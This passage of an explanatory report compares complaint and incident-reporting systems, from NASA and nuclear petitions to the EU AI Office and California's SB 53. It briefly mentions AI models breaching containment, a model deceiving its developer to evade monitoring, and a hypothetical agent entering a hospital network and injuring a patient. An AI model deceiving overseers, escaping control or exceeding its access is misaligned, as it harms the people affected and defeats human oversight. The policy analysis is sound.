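The reports can't show accident rates, for much the same reasons that reports about Essure couldn't show how often it caused harm. The programme also excludes accidents. And the waiver encourages pilots to report when they think they have broken a rule, so the number of reports can rise because more pilots have heard about the waiver.

NASA later tried to measure incident rates properly by interviewing more than 20,000 randomly chosen pilots about their recent flights. In 2007 the Associated Press reported that the survey had found far more near collisions and bird strikes than other monitoring systems had. NASA initially refused to release the results, partly because they might damage public confidence in airlines. It published an edited version after Congress objected.

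Accident statistics can't isolate the reporting system's effect on safety. Fatal airline accidents have fallen greatly since 1976, and people often credit the system, but the accident rate was already falling steeply before then. The TWA crash also led the FAA to require equipment that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground, and airlines later added collision warnings and better training.

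Corrected charts and procedures are better evidence, because one can trace a correction back to a particular report. They make it likely that the system has prevented some accidents, but they don't show how many. Britain and other countries have set up similar systems, which shows that aviation experts value the idea but not how well it works.

Reports also do little good if the regulator doesn't act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Pilots had told NASA in earlier years about close calls with helicopters there. In FAA data for October 2021 to December 2024, accident investigators found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The FAA closed the helicopter route only after the collision.

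## Petitions a regulator must answer: nuclear plants and British super-complaints

NASA can warn the FAA about a dangerous helicopter route, but it can't make the FAA explain why nothing has changed. Two other procedures require a regulator to answer outsiders. In the United States, anyone may petition the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, to act against a particular plant. In Britain, some organisations can file a super-complaint, a formal complaint about a practice that harms many consumers or internet users. The regulator usually has about three months to reply to a super-complaint.

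### How a nuclear petition works

Anyone can file a "2.206 petition", named after the section of the federal rules that provides for it. The petition can ask the NRC to modify, suspend or revoke a plant's licence, or to take other enforcement action. FDA citizen petitions, such as the one lawyers sent about Essure, are also open to anyone.

A petition must name the action requested and give specific facts to support it. The NRC does not accept general opposition to nuclear power or unsupported claims that a plant is dangerous. For example, someone might succeed by reporting that a backup pump had failed its last two tests and that the plant's owner had restarted the reactor anyway, but would fail by writing only that nobody should trust the owner.

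The NRC then deals with the petition in these steps:

1. The agency's executive director for operations passes the petition to the office responsible for the subject.
2. That office sets up a petition review board. According to the NRC (2010), a board typically includes a senior manager, technical experts, regional inspectors and legal advisers. It makes an initial assessment, and the petitioner can then meet the board to clarify or add to the petition.
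3. If the petition meets the criteria, the NRC publishes a notice and begins a full review. If not, the petitioner gets an ordinary letter in reply. The NRC aims to reach this point within 90 days.
4. The office drafts a decision for comment, ideally within another 120 days. The director then issues a final decision, which grants the request in whole or in part or denies it, and gives reasons.
5. The commissioners who head the agency have 25 days to take up the decision themselves. Otherwise it becomes final, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Updates Internal Guidance on Section 2.206 Petition Process* (2019) explains. The petitioner can't ask them to review it.

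A petitioner who loses usually can't get a court to review the decision either. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action, partly because the agency knows best how to use its limited staff and money. Federal appeals courts have applied this to the NRC's refusals. The presumption has exceptions, for instance if an agency has given up enforcing the law altogether, but they rarely help someone worried about one plant.

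### A petition from 2017

One petition that passed the acceptance test concerned the Byron plant in Illinois. The petitioner said that engineering managers had insisted equipment was operable, meaning fit to do its safety job, despite conflicting information. The petitioner also called the information the managers relied on "demonstrably irrelevant" (NRC, 2017).

The petitioner met the review board on April 13. The NRC accepted everything except one item, which did not ask for enforcement action. It appointed a petition manager, gave the petitioner the manager's phone number and published its notice on July 27. By then, more than three months after the meeting, it had not decided whether the claim was right. The NRC promised appropriate action "within a reasonable time", which is the wording of the rule and sets no deadline.

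This is a good claim for a safety reviewer, who can obtain the managers' evidence and check whether it relates to the equipment. But it would have been hard to write without knowing how the plant's engineers had reached their conclusion. Although the NRC lets anyone file, a member of the public living near a plant would seldom have this information.

### No orders from 38 petitions

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) examined the 38 petitions filed from fiscal 2013 through fiscal 2016 and found that none had led to an order.

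The auditors spoke to the people behind 20 of the petitions. Some thought the screening was inconsistent and biased against them. Some also saw a conflict of interest, because when a petition challenges an earlier NRC decision, the staff who made that decision may review it. NRC employees found the criteria subjective. They could reject a petition if a "proceeding" was already under way, but had no clear definition of the term. Some had spent more than 150 hours on a single petition. The auditors concluded that staff followed the guidance, but that it was so unclear that they could reject petitions they should have accepted and accept ones they should have rejected.

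Slides from a Commission briefing, published by the NRC (2018), defend the screening as reasonable because petitions are not meant to reopen issues the agency has already dealt with through other processes, or to address general concerns. That is a fair answer to some of the rejected petitioners. An order is also the strongest response available, so a count of orders would miss any petition that prompted an inspection or persuaded a company to repair something before the NRC ordered it to.

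The NRC could have counted these lesser results to answer critics who say the process lets people protest but changes nothing. But the auditors found no sign that it had ever formally assessed the process, although it had promised in 2003 to do so periodically. The lack of figures weakens the agency's defence more than the lack of orders does.

The NRC began reviewing its petition guidance in 2009 and replaced it in March 2019. The new version clarifies the acceptance criteria, and staff now assess the process every three years. The 38 petitions all came before these changes, so they can't show how well the current version works.

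A later inquiry by the inspector general found a different problem in the handling of a petition about a gas pipeline near the Indian Point plant in New York. In February 2020 the inspector general concluded that the review board "did not accurately communicate its analytical work performed", as a later NRC document records. The agency's own experts acknowledged that the board had not documented its analysis in a director's decision, as the procedure required. A board can evidently study a claim in some depth and still not give the petitioner the reasoned decision that is supposed to be the main benefit of petitioning.

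### Who may file a super-complaint about finance

British law lets far fewer people file but gives them a firmer right to a reply. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms, must answer super-complaints only from consumer bodies that the government has designated. One is Which?, a consumer association. The FCA has 90 days to publish how it proposes to deal with a super-complaint, according to the law firm HFW's *FCA faces call to action in a super-complaint over consumer harm*.

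Limiting the right to a few organisations makes a deadline like this realistic, because they can do the research before they file. The complaint must also concern a feature of a market, such as its structure or the way firms behave, that could significantly damage consumers' interests. A customer with a rejected claim would instead go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles individual disputes.

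### What Which? obtained from the FCA

On September 23, 2025, Which? complained that home and travel insurers handled claims badly and sold policies in ways that left customers confused about their cover. It also accused the FCA of failing to enforce its own rules. According to Which?'s *Addressing poor consumer outcomes in home and travel insurance*, the FCA had found "ongoing customer harm" that July but done too little about it.

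The evidence included 24 interviews, a survey of 3,322 people who had made claims, and an analysis of the ombudsman's decisions. Which? also included an expert legal review of insurance policies and the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request. Few individuals could have gathered this much evidence.

The FCA replied on December 18, after 86 days. Its data partly supported the complaint. In 2024 insurers accepted 99 percent of motor claims but only 63 percent of claims on buildings-only home policies, according to the FCA's *Response to Which?'s super-complaint* (2025). The FCA cautioned that its figures include people who report a loss their policy doesn't cover, so the gap partly reflects misunderstanding. But if many customers misunderstand what they bought, the way insurers sell the policies also deserves attention, as Which? had argued.

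The complaint's effect is harder to judge. The FCA reported two enforcement investigations, independent reviews of three firms and a request that 13 home insurers re-examine how they had handled storm claims or cash settlements, but it presented all of these as results of its own July review. It labelled four of the ten items in its plan as ongoing, one as expanded and five as new. Most of the new work involved studying the market, including how different ways of selling insurance affect customers. The most concrete new promise was to follow up with insurers on particular policy terms that Which? had questioned.

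The FCA and Which? described the result differently. The FCA rejected the charge that it had done too little. Sobers wrote in *FCA responds to Which? insurance super-complaint*, an article for Which?, that the regulator agreed about the failings and would launch two targeted investigations of the markets. These appear to be the planned work on claims handling and sales, not the two enforcement investigations, which had already begun. Insurance Post's headline, *FCA partly rebuffs Which? but widens insurance crackdown*, seems the fairest summary. The ABI, the insurers' trade body, wrote in *The industry's response to super-complaint from Which?* that it wanted the FCA's earlier recommendations to have time to work.

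The reply also showed that the FCA had closed 554 whistleblower reports about insurance since January 2022. It took significant action on 19 of them and milder action, such as contacting the firm, on 246. Another 246 informed its supervision without leading to direct action, and 43 did not sufficiently indicate harm. The FCA graded these outcomes itself, and confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking individual cases. Still, the figures give critics a basis for challenging the regulator, which the NRC's auditors lacked for petitions.

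### Super-complaints to Ofcom

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires many online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful material. It has accepted super-complaints since January 1, 2026. Instead of naming organisations in advance, the government set four criteria in the UK Government's *Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025*. An organisation must:

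- represent users of online services, the public or a particular group of either;
- be independent of the services that Ofcom regulates, though it may take money from them;
- routinely make significant expert contributions to public discussion of online safety; and
- be likely to follow Ofcom's guidance.

Posts on social media don't count as evidence of expertise, so a large following won't qualify anyone. Which? pointed out that a charity for older people might be the first to notice that an online service was harming them, but have no record of speaking about online safety. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) responds that Ofcom can't change criteria set by law, and that an ineligible organisation can still write to it informally.

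The complaint must show a material risk of significant harm, of a significant restriction on lawful speech, or of some other significant adverse impact. A complaint about only one service or company must also be particularly important or concern effects on a particularly large number of people. The evidence has to be current, objective and detailed enough for Ofcom to verify. Which? worried that outsiders can't see a company's internal systems and so can't prove what caused a harm. Ofcom replied that complainants don't have to prove causation conclusively. Without that concession, only companies' own employees could have met the standard for many harms.

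Ofcom has 30 days to decide whether the organisation is eligible and another 90 to respond, though it can pause the countdown while it waits for information. It must publish a summary of the complaint, its response and its reasons, even if it rejects an eligible organisation's complaint. The same organisation normally has to wait six months before filing again. Members of the public can report a concern through a separate portal, but Ofcom's *Online safety super-complaints* (2026) states that the regulator has no power to investigate individual complaints.

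Nobody had filed a super-complaint by July 16, 2026, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). Before the system opened, Meta had warned that Ofcom's reading of "significant adverse impact" was too broad, while Which?, in *Ofcom's consultation on draft guidance for super complaints*, thought Ofcom was being "overly restrictive" in many places. Six months without a filing fits the concern about restrictiveness slightly better, but it is weak evidence for either view because good research takes time and super-complaints can be rare. Consumer bodies had used the FCA's version only once in more than a decade before the insurance complaint, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Which? super-complaint to the FCA*.

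### Whether chatbots are covered

An organisation can file a super-complaint only about services that the Online Safety Act regulates, and the Act doesn't cover some chatbots. According to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026), a chatbot is outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornographic content. The Act therefore covers a chatbot that searches the web for answers or is built into a social network, but a companion app that only talks to its user may fall outside it.

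This gap is awkward because many chatbot users are children. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that a smaller share of adults, about two-thirds, use them. Ofcom also found that 9 percent of the children who use chatbots have turned to one for company or someone to talk to. The government plans to make chatbot providers deal with illegal content and to ban under-18s from sexualised chatbots.

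Even when the Act covers a service, Ofcom may lack the power to deal with a particular problem. It may then answer a super-complaint by referring the matter to another regulator or to the government. Ofcom can also investigate without waiting for a super-complaint. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the social network X after reports that people were using X's chatbot, Grok, to create intimate images without consent.

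### Open access or a firm duty to reply

The NRC received fewer than ten petitions a year in the period its auditors studied, so it has not had the volume of complaints that might lead a regulator to restrict access. In 2025 the CFPB received about 38 complaints every three minutes. A consumer can complain to the CFPB about a personal problem and hope for a correction or a refund, whereas a petitioner has to investigate a nuclear plant and gets no personal benefit. However, the petition figures date from before AI tools made long, plausible letters easy to write, so a new procedure might attract more petitions.

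Restricting who can file super-complaints can keep problems from being raised, and a count of filings doesn't measure this. Which? chose insurance because it had studied insurance for years. If no eligible organisation has the money or interest to research a problem, nobody can force Ofcom or the FCA to respond to it. An engineer who knows of one dangerous plant can petition the NRC, but would have to persuade an eligible organisation to file a British super-complaint about one dangerous product.

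The British duty to reply is better designed. The NRC has to issue a reasoned decision only once it has accepted a petition, so it can easily avoid issuing one by screening the petition out. Once Ofcom has found an organisation eligible, it must publish its reasons whether it screens the complaint out or goes on to decide it. The NRC could do the same for the petitions it screens out with little extra work, since its review boards already have to decide why those petitions fail.

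A deadline doesn't remove the conflict of interest that nuclear petitioners complained about. Like the nuclear regulator, the FCA had to judge a complaint about its own performance, and it largely defended itself. But it had to respond publicly within 90 days, in enough detail for readers to tell its new work from what it had already planned.

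## The European AI Office's three reporting routes

The EU's AI Office has a much weaker duty to respond to most complainants than Ofcom has to eligible organisations. Its form for the general public excludes complaints about how frontier developers test their models for severe risks. People who work for those developers, and businesses that build products on their models, have separate reporting routes.

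All three routes are for suspected breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act has different rules for models and systems. A model is the trained program, and a system is a product people use. For example, ChatGPT is a system OpenAI built on its own models, and another company might build a tutoring app on the same models.

### Who can report what

The whistleblower tool opened in November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) describes it as the world's first channel specifically for AI insiders. AIWI supports whistleblowers and gave the AI Office some advice on the tool's policies, so it isn't neutral. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) followed on July 31, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. The Commission hasn't said when the general complaints tool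 opened, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

| | General complaints tool | Downstream provider channel | Whistleblower tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 85 | Article 89(2) | Article 87, which applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to the Act |
| Who may use it | Any person or organisation | Companies whose AI systems run on another company's general-purpose model | People with a professional connection to the company |
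| Against whom | Companies whose AI systems the AI Office supervises | Providers of general-purpose models | Either kind of company |
| About what | Breaches of the Act, except Articles 53 to 55 | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 | Any breach of the Act, and other practices that could endanger rights, health or public trust |
| Anonymous | No | No | Yes, if the person wishes |
| What happens next | Reference number; notice if the complaint is outside the AI Office's remit; referral elsewhere with consent | Reference number; notice if the complaint is ineligible; a chance to comment before the Commission closes a case that the complaint started | Confirmation within 7 days; feedback within 3 months, or 6 at most |

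The general tool covers only the systems that the AI Office supervises itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, describes two kinds. In the first, the same company or group developed both the system and its underlying model, as with ChatGPT. The second kind is part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as Instagram or Google Search. National authorities supervise other systems, including some that would otherwise fall into the first group, such as AI for critical infrastructure. PPC Land noticed that the tool's page lists fewer of these exceptions than the law does, so some people may complain to the wrong authority.

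The whistleblower tool requires a professional connection, but a fairly broad range of connections qualifies. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, and AIWI adds suppliers. But AIWI also says the person must have learned the information in a professional context, so a shareholder in Google's parent company who read about a problem in a newspaper would probably not qualify.

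### The duties that the public form excludes

Articles 53 to 55 contain most of the Act's requirements for companies that provide general-purpose models. These companies must keep technical documentation, give certain information to businesses that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The most advanced models are classed as having systemic risk, meaning they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their providers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

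The European Commission tells people not to use the general tool for any of this. Under the Act, a member of the public who believes a frontier developer skipped its risk assessment has no formal way to complain. A newspaper that thinks a developer ignored the copyright rules can formally complain only if it has built its own product on the developer's model.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that a company has breached the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority (Springlex, *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, 2024). These authorities check products, and the AI Office acts as one only for AI systems. The Commission's powers over models come from a separate set of rules, which give only downstream providers a right to complain. The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office more systems to supervise and allowed it to act on Article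 85 complaints about them, but left the complaint rights in Articles 85 and 89 unchanged. Other people therefore have no right under these rules to complain about models, and the AI Office could not change that just by redesigning the form.

Limiting these complaints is defensible, because outsiders rarely see how a company tests its models and an open form can attract many complaints, as the CFPB's has. But some breaches of Articles 53 to 55 are easy for anyone to see. For example, a member of the public can check whether a company has published a summary of its training data as well as an official can.

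Downstream providers, the companies that build on a model, know whether they received the documentation they need. They probably know little more than the public about the developer's tests for severe risks, so they are poorly placed to report breaches in that area. To file a complaint, they must also accuse a supplier they depend on, under their own name. PPC Land expects this to affect how often companies use the channel.

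A campaign group might try to qualify as a downstream provider by releasing a simple app built on the model it wants to complain about. The form requires complainants to explain why they qualify, and the AI Office could decide that such a group doesn't.

Insiders are the most likely to have evidence of skipped or misleading tests. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, confirms that the whistleblower route covers these duties.

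### Where two invented complaints would go

Suppose Ana, who lives in Portugal, asks a chatbot for advice about her debts. She asks whether she is talking to a person, and it says yes. Since August 2, 2026 chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Ana has saved the conversation, so she has a good complaint. Where she should send it depends on who made the chatbot:

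- If the company that developed the model also made the chatbot, she can use the general tool. She must give her name, her contact details, the country where it happened and a detailed description.
- She can also use the general tool if the chatbot is part of a very large platform such as Facebook.
- If a Portuguese start-up built the chatbot on somebody else's model, the complaint belongs with the Portuguese authority. The AI Office can forward it if Ana agrees.

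Ana may not know whose model the chatbot uses, so the offer to forward complaints is useful. The tool would help her less if her complaint were that the chatbot had given her ruinous advice. It accepts complaints only under the AI Act, not under consumer law, so she would have to find a rule in the Act that the company had broken.

Suppose Ben, a retired chemist in Ireland, reads the safety report for a new frontier model. The developer promised in its safety framework to test whether each new model could help someone make a chemical weapon, but the report doesn't mention such a test. Ben can't use the general tool, because assessing this kind of risk is an Article 55 duty. He can't use the downstream channel either, because he has no product that runs on the model.

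A company that sells a laboratory assistant built on the model could submit Ben's complaint as its own. An engineer at the developer could do better by anonymously reporting that managers had cancelled the test and attaching their message cancelling it. Ben can still write to the AI Office, talk to a journalist or look for a company willing to complain, but none of this gives him the standing of a complainant under the Act.

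### Whether outsiders can reach the scientific panel

Ben could also write to one of the 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists them, including Miles Brundage, the first author of the paper on frontier AI auditing, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The panel can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. It needs reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that the model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

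1. Any member may start preparing an alert at any time, without waiting for a request from the AI Office.
2. At least a simple majority of the panel must vote to send it, which means 31 members if all 60 seats are filled.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, counted from the day it has all the information it needs.
4. If it decides to do nothing, it closes the alert.

Outsiders have no right to request an alert, but they can supply material for one, since an alert may include information the panel gathered on its own initiative. The panel can also hold a hearing with outside groups if at least three members ask for one and the chair agrees. The Commission publishes the conclusions and a list of participants, so a hearing would be a poor choice for an engineer who wants to stay anonymous, though it might suit Ben.

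Unlike the general tool, the panel has specialists who can recognise a serious technical concern even if the person raising it isn't entitled to file a complaint. But Ben would have to persuade one busy expert to take up his concern, and that expert would then have to persuade 30 others.

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (November 25, 2026) reports that panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it affected the EU and what the company changed as a result. The Commission doesn't describe the requests as a response to a qualified alert.

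### No duty to open a case

An authority must take an Article 85 complaint "into account", but the AI Office doesn't have to investigate it. Under the July 2026 amendments, the Office "may" use its powers after receiving one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the European Commission brings cases against model providers, also uses "may".

A national authority gets a much better answer than Ana would. If it has good reason to suspect a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the AI Office to look into it. The AI Office must reply within four months and either say that it intends to act or explain why not. So it may help Ana to send her evidence to the Portuguese authority too and ask it to make such a request. This procedure doesn't exist for complaints about models, so it wouldn't help Ben.

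A downstream provider has one extra right, but only if its complaint leads the Commission to open proceedings. The Commission must then let the downstream provider comment before closing them.

Whistleblowers have the firmest promise of a reply, according to AIWI. The AI Office has committed to confirming receipt within seven days and reporting back within three months by default, or six at most. People who report anonymously can receive these updates and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Oddly, people who give their name when using the general tool get no similar deadline.

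### What an investigation can involve

The Commission can demand far more from a model provider than any complainant could supply. For an evaluation, it may request access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and everything the provider's own employees can reach. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. METR's access at Anthropic is similar in some ways, but voluntary.

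The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if the model seems to breach the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

For AI systems, the amendments let officials enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, but only in the EU. This makes the powers less useful against a developer that does most of its work in California. The AI Office can also impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to cooperate, and can make a company that breached the rules pay for the investigation.

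When a case about an AI system ends, the AI Office must publish its decision, even if it found no breach. The publication must name the parties and state any penalties. If a complaint never leads to a case, there is no decision to publish.

Some complaints about models would also be too early. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that full enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025.

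### Who can read the file

The AI Office treats complaints as confidential, but an accused company has a right to know the evidence against it. Under the rules for model providers, a company that has received the Commission's preliminary findings can see every document cited in them, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the company can usually read the whole file unredacted, but they must promise not to show it to the company. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from them if the harm from disclosing it would outweigh the company's need for it in its defence.

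Anyone who volunteers documents to the Commission is treated as having agreed to this. A downstream provider that complains should therefore expect its supplier to find out who complained. The AI Office keeps the personal data for ten years after closing a file, according to PPC Land, and then transfers the file to the Commission's historical archives.

Whistleblowers have more protection. According to AIWI, three staff members receive all whistleblower reports, and the AI Office needs the whistleblower's consent before it shares identifying information with anyone else. AIWI says it can't verify how well this works in practice.

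A document can also reveal its source without containing a name. If only five people received the message cancelling Ben's chemical weapons test, the company would have five suspects as soon as it learned that the AI Office had a copy. The AI Office could reduce this risk by using the tip to decide what to look for, and then demanding that the company hand over all messages about the testing schedule.

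### Protection from retaliation since August 2026

For the whistleblower tool's first eight months, until August 2, 2026, most people who used it had to rely on the AI Office to keep their identities secret. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* reported the Commission's warning that the law did not protect them from retaliation by their employers if they broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the AI Act. AIWI argued that the Whistleblower Directive already covered the Act because it applied to product safety laws, but a worker would have taken a considerable risk by relying on that argument.

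The directive now clearly covers these reports. It protects whistleblowers who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it, and they don't have to prove that a breach occurred. An engineer who reports that a test was cancelled is therefore still protected if another team turns out to have run it.

But the protection applies only to people whose employment contracts come under EU law. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* points out that people elsewhere can use the tool, but the AI Office can't protect them from their employers. This is probably the tool's greatest limitation, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California. Some American workers may qualify for the SEC's protections instead, but only through a separate procedure. The AI Office also doesn't pay rewards, so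 an engineer in San Francisco would report to it mainly because it has the expertise and power to act.

### Results so far

The Commission's descriptions of the three routes don't include the number of reports received or any case that began with a report. The two complaint routes are only a few months old, so little can be inferred from the lack of cases. The whistleblower tool has been open for a year, long enough for the AI Office to have gathered some useful figures.

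The AI Office's first known enforcement steps did not obviously depend on complaints. On August 29 it sent formal information requests to two groups of companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set, reportedly sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Officials could have noticed that the summaries were missing without receiving a complaint. The later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents that probably included the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had itself disclosed.

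A whistleblower may still have helped with any of these. The AI Office can't disclose that without endangering the person, but it could publish each year how many reports each route received and how many led to an information request or an investigation. Britain's FCA has published similar figures for insurance.

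## California's reporting portal and the complaint against OpenAI

California's portal for AI incidents exists because of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. Anyone can file a report, including Ben, the retired chemist who couldn't use the EU's general tool. But the portal is only for very serious events, which don't include a missing safety test.

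The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and they face fines if they don't.

### What a report must contain

The portal belongs to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites developers and members of the public to submit reports confidentially. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires four items:

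- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it counts as a critical safety incident;
- a brief description in plain language; and
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

Suppose an AI agent enters a hospital's network without the hospital's permission, changes the dose on a drug pump and injures a patient. The hospital can report the date, describe what happened and argue that somebody lost control of the model. But it probably can't tell whether the developer was using the model internally or a customer had started the agent. The law doesn't specify whether the hospital may answer "unknown" to that question.

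The second item is harder for most people, because they have to apply a legal definition. An event must fit one of four categories:

| Critical safety incident | Harm required | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury | The injury, but probably not the theft |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | The disaster, but perhaps not the part AI played in it |
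| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | The injury, and sometimes what the model did |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | None | Almost nothing |

A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model might help someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, might carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or might evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion threshold.

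Only the fourth category covers a warning sign before anyone is hurt, and it is the one outsiders are least able to see. The model must be deceiving its developer, so a user who catches a chatbot lying cannot report it under this category. The category also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, which rules out many experiments outside researchers might run.

The third category is the most realistic for the public, since one injured person is enough. Even then, the report would probably come from whoever runs the affected computers, like the hospital in the example, rather than from an ordinary AI user. A parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot's advice would have trouble showing that anyone had lost control of the model. That complaint belongs with the authorities that enforce consumer protection law.

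### What the state must do with a report

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review reports from the public, so it could legally leave every public report unread. The law also doesn't require the office to confirm that it received a report or tell the sender what it did.

The number of complaints the CFPB receives through an open form is a reasonable argument for some discretion. But the legislature could have required a review when the report comes from an organisation whose systems were affected. Such reports would be few and would usually include technical records that staff could check. The office also receives summaries, normally every three months, of the largest developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so it has some confidential information to compare with a report.

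Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can sue for it. The emergency office can pass reports to other agencies, the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

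Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The legislature reasoned that they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information. CalMatters, a news organisation that covers California politics, points out that the public won't learn which models were involved.

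The annual report also only has to cover incidents that the office has reviewed, so a low total could mean either that few people reported anything or that staff didn't read the reports they received.

### An attack outside the definition

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 showed how narrow the definition is. The attack triggered no duty to report under SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. No one had reported a death or an injury. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked and had good reason to complain, but it would have struggled to fit the attack into any of the four categories.

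On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose such attacks. Later that month, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposal covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. That would have included the attack on Hugging Face, but it is fairly narrow, since an agent could escape and do damage without accessing anyone's confidential data.

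In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. The recommendations, released on November 18, would require developers to report more kinds of incidents, and to do so within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They are not yet law, but legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting.

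A wider definition would help outsiders as well as the state, because the victim of a break-in could then file a valid report. But the recommendations CalMatters lists don't include a duty to review reports from the public.

### The Midas Project's complaint

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 concerned a company's safety commitments rather than an incident. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that watches AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework promised. Nolan (2026) set out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

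OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at the time sorted models by how dangerous their abilities were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity. The framework called for special safeguards against models in that category acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

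OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report it published with the model, it said the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report clarified what it had always meant. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, so the extra safeguards weren't required.

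The two sides therefore disagreed about both what OpenAI had promised and what the model could do. On the first point, the timing counts against OpenAI, which could have rewritten an unclear passage before releasing a model that depended on it. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and didn't find the passage ambiguous.

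The question of autonomy is harder for outsiders to settle. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. That makes OpenAI's conclusion look doubtful, but a model can outperform its rivals and still fall short of whatever level of autonomy OpenAI had in mind.

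### Why it was a matter for the attorney general

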